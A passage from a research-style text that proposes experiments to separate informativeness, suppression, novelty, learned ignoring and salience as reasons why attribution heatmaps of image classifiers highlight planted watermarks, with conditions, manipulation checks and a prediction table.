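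The tests have several limits, some serious for images. Two of the four classes require that a feature not be associated with the target, and three require at least one negative result, which may only mean there was too little data. In the brain study, a source needed a combined p-value above 0.10 to count as unnecessary, and one qualified with 0.126. A linear test can also miss a non-linear association.

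Shuffling a feature is an imperfect way to test whether a model uses it, because shuffling also creates unfamiliar combinations of features. Weichwald and colleagues note that such tests are biased towards finding that a feature is needed.

The rules also rely on *faithfulness*, the assumption that variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. XOR violates this, so the tests would classify both of its features as suppressors.

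Neighboring pixels in an image are often nearly identical, so we can remove almost any one of them without making prediction worse. If each pixel were a separate feature, nearly every informative pixel would count as redundant. It is better to treat a whole region, such as the watermark, as one feature.

The association test is easy with a planted mark because the researchers decide which pictures get it. The use test is harder because adding the mark to a picture doesn't change the output, whether the network suppresses the mark perfectly or ignores it. To tell these two cases apart, we have to change the part of the mark that helps the network without changing the part that covers the animal.

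### A mark that can or cannot act as a suppressor

Clark and colleagues suggest that future studies systematically vary salience, informativeness, suppression and novelty. The following design is a proposal for doing so, and other researchers have already carried out parts of it.

The simplest step would be to place the mark either on the animal or beside it. A mark beside the animal covers nothing useful to the network if the background is uninformative, which the researchers could ensure by pasting cut-out animals onto randomly chosen backgrounds. But a mark on the animal has the problem described above, because its pixels also show the animal.

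A mark with two parts would avoid this. It has a translucent veil over the animal and a small tab on a plain strip of background, and the researchers measure attribution only on the tab. In the watermark formula, x′ = 1 − m(1 − x), a smaller m makes the mark more opaque. Each marked picture gets an m of 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, chosen at random and independently of the class.

In the *linked* condition, the veil and the tab of a picture have the same m. Suppose a covered pixel has a value of 0.76. Its original value was 0.20 if m is 0.3, 0.60 if m is 0.6 and 0.73 if m is 0.9, so the same pixel could be dark fur or light fur. The tab is a suppressor because it shows which original value is right, although it is unrelated to the class.

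In the *unlinked* condition, the researchers choose m separately for the veil and the tab. The tab is then as common and visible as before, but it carries no information about the veil. Any difference in the tab's attribution between the two groups of networks must therefore come from the tab's usefulness. Haufe and colleagues list lighting, weather and objects in front of the target as possible suppressors in photographs, and the veil is a controlled version of these.

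### Exposure, starting point and contrast

The 2026 experiment had only two levels of class-independent exposure, 0 and 50%. Intermediate levels would show how much exposure makes a mark familiar. For these conditions, the researchers would use only the tab, so that suppression cannot interfere.

The earlier linear model helps to choose the levels. Training removes a useless weight at a speed proportional to the pixel's variance. If a share p of the pictures has a mark with a brightness of 0.8 on black, the variance is 0.64·p(1 − p). With the training settings of the watermark study, the fraction of the initial weight that remains after 100 passes is about

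e^(−0.525 − 336·p(1 − p))

The random response is 59% for a mark that never appears, 42% for one that appears on 0.1% of the pictures, and 2% for one that appears on 1%. In this model, 67 marked pictures out of 6,720 are enough to remove nearly all of it. Steps of 10% would skip the range where this drop happens, so levels of 0, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50% would be better, although a deep network may need more marked pictures than a linear model.

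Comparing exposed and unexposed networks only after training cannot show whether novelty raises the RIW or familiarity lowers it. To separate these explanations, researchers could start both networks from identical random weights, so that they begin with the same RIW, and compute it before training and at regular intervals during training. If the RIW rises in the unexposed network and stays level in the exposed one, novelty raises it. If the RIW falls in the exposed network and stays level in the unexposed one, the exposed network has learned to ignore the mark.

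In a linear model with random weights, integrated gradients should give an RIW close to the raw picture's, which was 1.40 in the watermark study. If an untrained convolutional network started near 1.40, learned ignoring could not explain why the networks that never saw the mark ended at 2.38. But the untrained value might be higher, since random convolutional networks also respond to edges. The RIW can also change because the network's response to the animals changes, so the researchers should record the attribution to the tab separately.

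The researchers could also make two tabs, A and B, with the same area, brightness and total edge length. They would train half of the exposed networks with A and half with B, then test every network with both. Each test picture would then be familiar to one group and new to the other, which rules out differences in salience as an explanation. This would also show whether networks learn to ignore only the tab they were trained with or stamps in general. If they ignore only that tab, exposed networks should give the other tab as much attribution as unexposed networks do.

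The three values of m change a pixel of 0.2 to 0.76, 0.52 or 0.28, so the mark ranges from obvious to barely visible. The researchers should test all networks separately at each contrast level. They should also repeat the experiment with inverted encoding to separate the effect of pixel values from that of edges.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that contrast can also affect what a network learns. They generated data with two features, one more predictive and the other easier to extract, for instance because it had a larger amplitude. They measured how closely a network's predictions followed each feature and subtracted how closely the best possible classifier's predictions would follow it. When the difference in amplitude was large enough, networks relied more on the larger-amplitude feature even though it was less predictive. In pictures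 of a circle and a square, a standard image network also relied more on the larger shape when it was less predictive.

A brighter mark could therefore get more attribution in a confounded network because the network relies on it more. If every network trained with the mark is given all three contrasts, the researchers can measure reliance on the mark at each contrast and check whether attribution rises faster than reliance. The networks trained without the mark are a cleaner test of salience, since its contrast cannot have affected their training.

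The closest precedent for this part of the design is the work of Hermann and colleagues, who crossed predictiveness with ease of extraction but measured reliance, not attribution. They also describe a study by Tartaglini and colleagues in which pretrained networks classified more by shape when a background texture was made more transparent. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a shortcut's measured availability, meaning how readily a network can use it, was higher when the shortcut correlated more strongly with the correct label. The design therefore has to vary visibility and association independently. Among the studies of planted features, Zhou and colleagues varied the strength of each alteration, but all of their networks needed the alteration to predict the label.

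### Checking that each condition worked

Each condition needs a *manipulation check*, a test that it had its intended effect. For the confounded networks, the drop in AUROC on balanced pictures already provides this check. The spurious score of Adebayo and colleagues is an alternative that also identifies networks that do not rely on the mark.

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) describes two stricter checks for text. A model trained with a planted shortcut should be almost 100% accurate on artificial test data in which only the shortcut predicts the label. A model trained on the original data should do no better than chance on the same test data. To apply these checks to the tab, the researchers could use pictures of random noise, half of them with the tab. Confounded networks should classify the pictures with the tab as dogs and the others as cats, and the other networks should show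 no such preference. A failure would be hard to interpret because pictures of noise are themselves new to the networks.

For suppression, the researchers can swap the tabs between pictures and leave the veils unchanged. A linked network that uses the tab will correct the animal by the wrong amount and lose accuracy. An unlinked network should not be affected. The balanced networks in the 2026 experiment lacked this check. If the linked networks lose no accuracy, they have not learned to use the tab, and their heatmaps provide no evidence about suppression.

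They can also directly check one proposed mechanism for novelty by counting the neurons that the tab activates but no training picture does. If there are hardly any, leftover random weights above them are unlikely to explain a high score.

### What each explanation predicts for the tab

The table shows how the rise in RIW from adding the tab should differ between conditions if only one explanation were true:

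| Explanation | Confounded compared with balanced | Linked compared with unlinked | As exposure increases from 0 to 50% | As contrast increases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | Higher | Same | No change | Follows measured reliance |
| Suppression | Same | Higher | No change | No clear prediction |
| Novelty | Same | Same | Falls towards the untrained level | No clear prediction |
| Learned ignoring | Possibly higher | Possibly higher | Falls below the untrained level | No clear prediction |
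| Salience | Same | Same | No change | Rises in all networks, including untrained ones |

Learned ignoring could produce the same difference between linked and unlinked networks as suppression, because only the unlinked networks have a reason to ignore the tab. If learned ignoring is the only cause, the linked networks should not give the tab more attribution than the networks that never saw it.

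Several explanations are probably partly true, so the experiment should estimate how large each difference is. The statistical model should include the interaction between training and the mark's presence, and treat each network, rather than each picture, as one observation of a training condition. The researchers should report signed scores alongside absolute ones and compute the same ratio for the animal, whose outline they know because they cut it out.

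The design has eight training conditions: five levels of exposure to the tab alone, one confounded condition, and the linked and unlinked veils. Each condition is run with two encodings, and each combination uses 12 networks, for a total of 192. Clark and colleagues report results for up to 225 networks in the three versions of their watermark study, so training this many is realistic.

The linked condition is the most likely to fail. If the tab is more than 22 pixels from the veil, the span of the watermark networks' convolutional layers, only the fully connected layers can combine the two, and they may not learn to do so from a few thousand pictures. Placing the tab close to the animal would make the combination easier to learn. A vision transformer would also be worth testing in the linked condition, since it can compare distant patches in its early layers.
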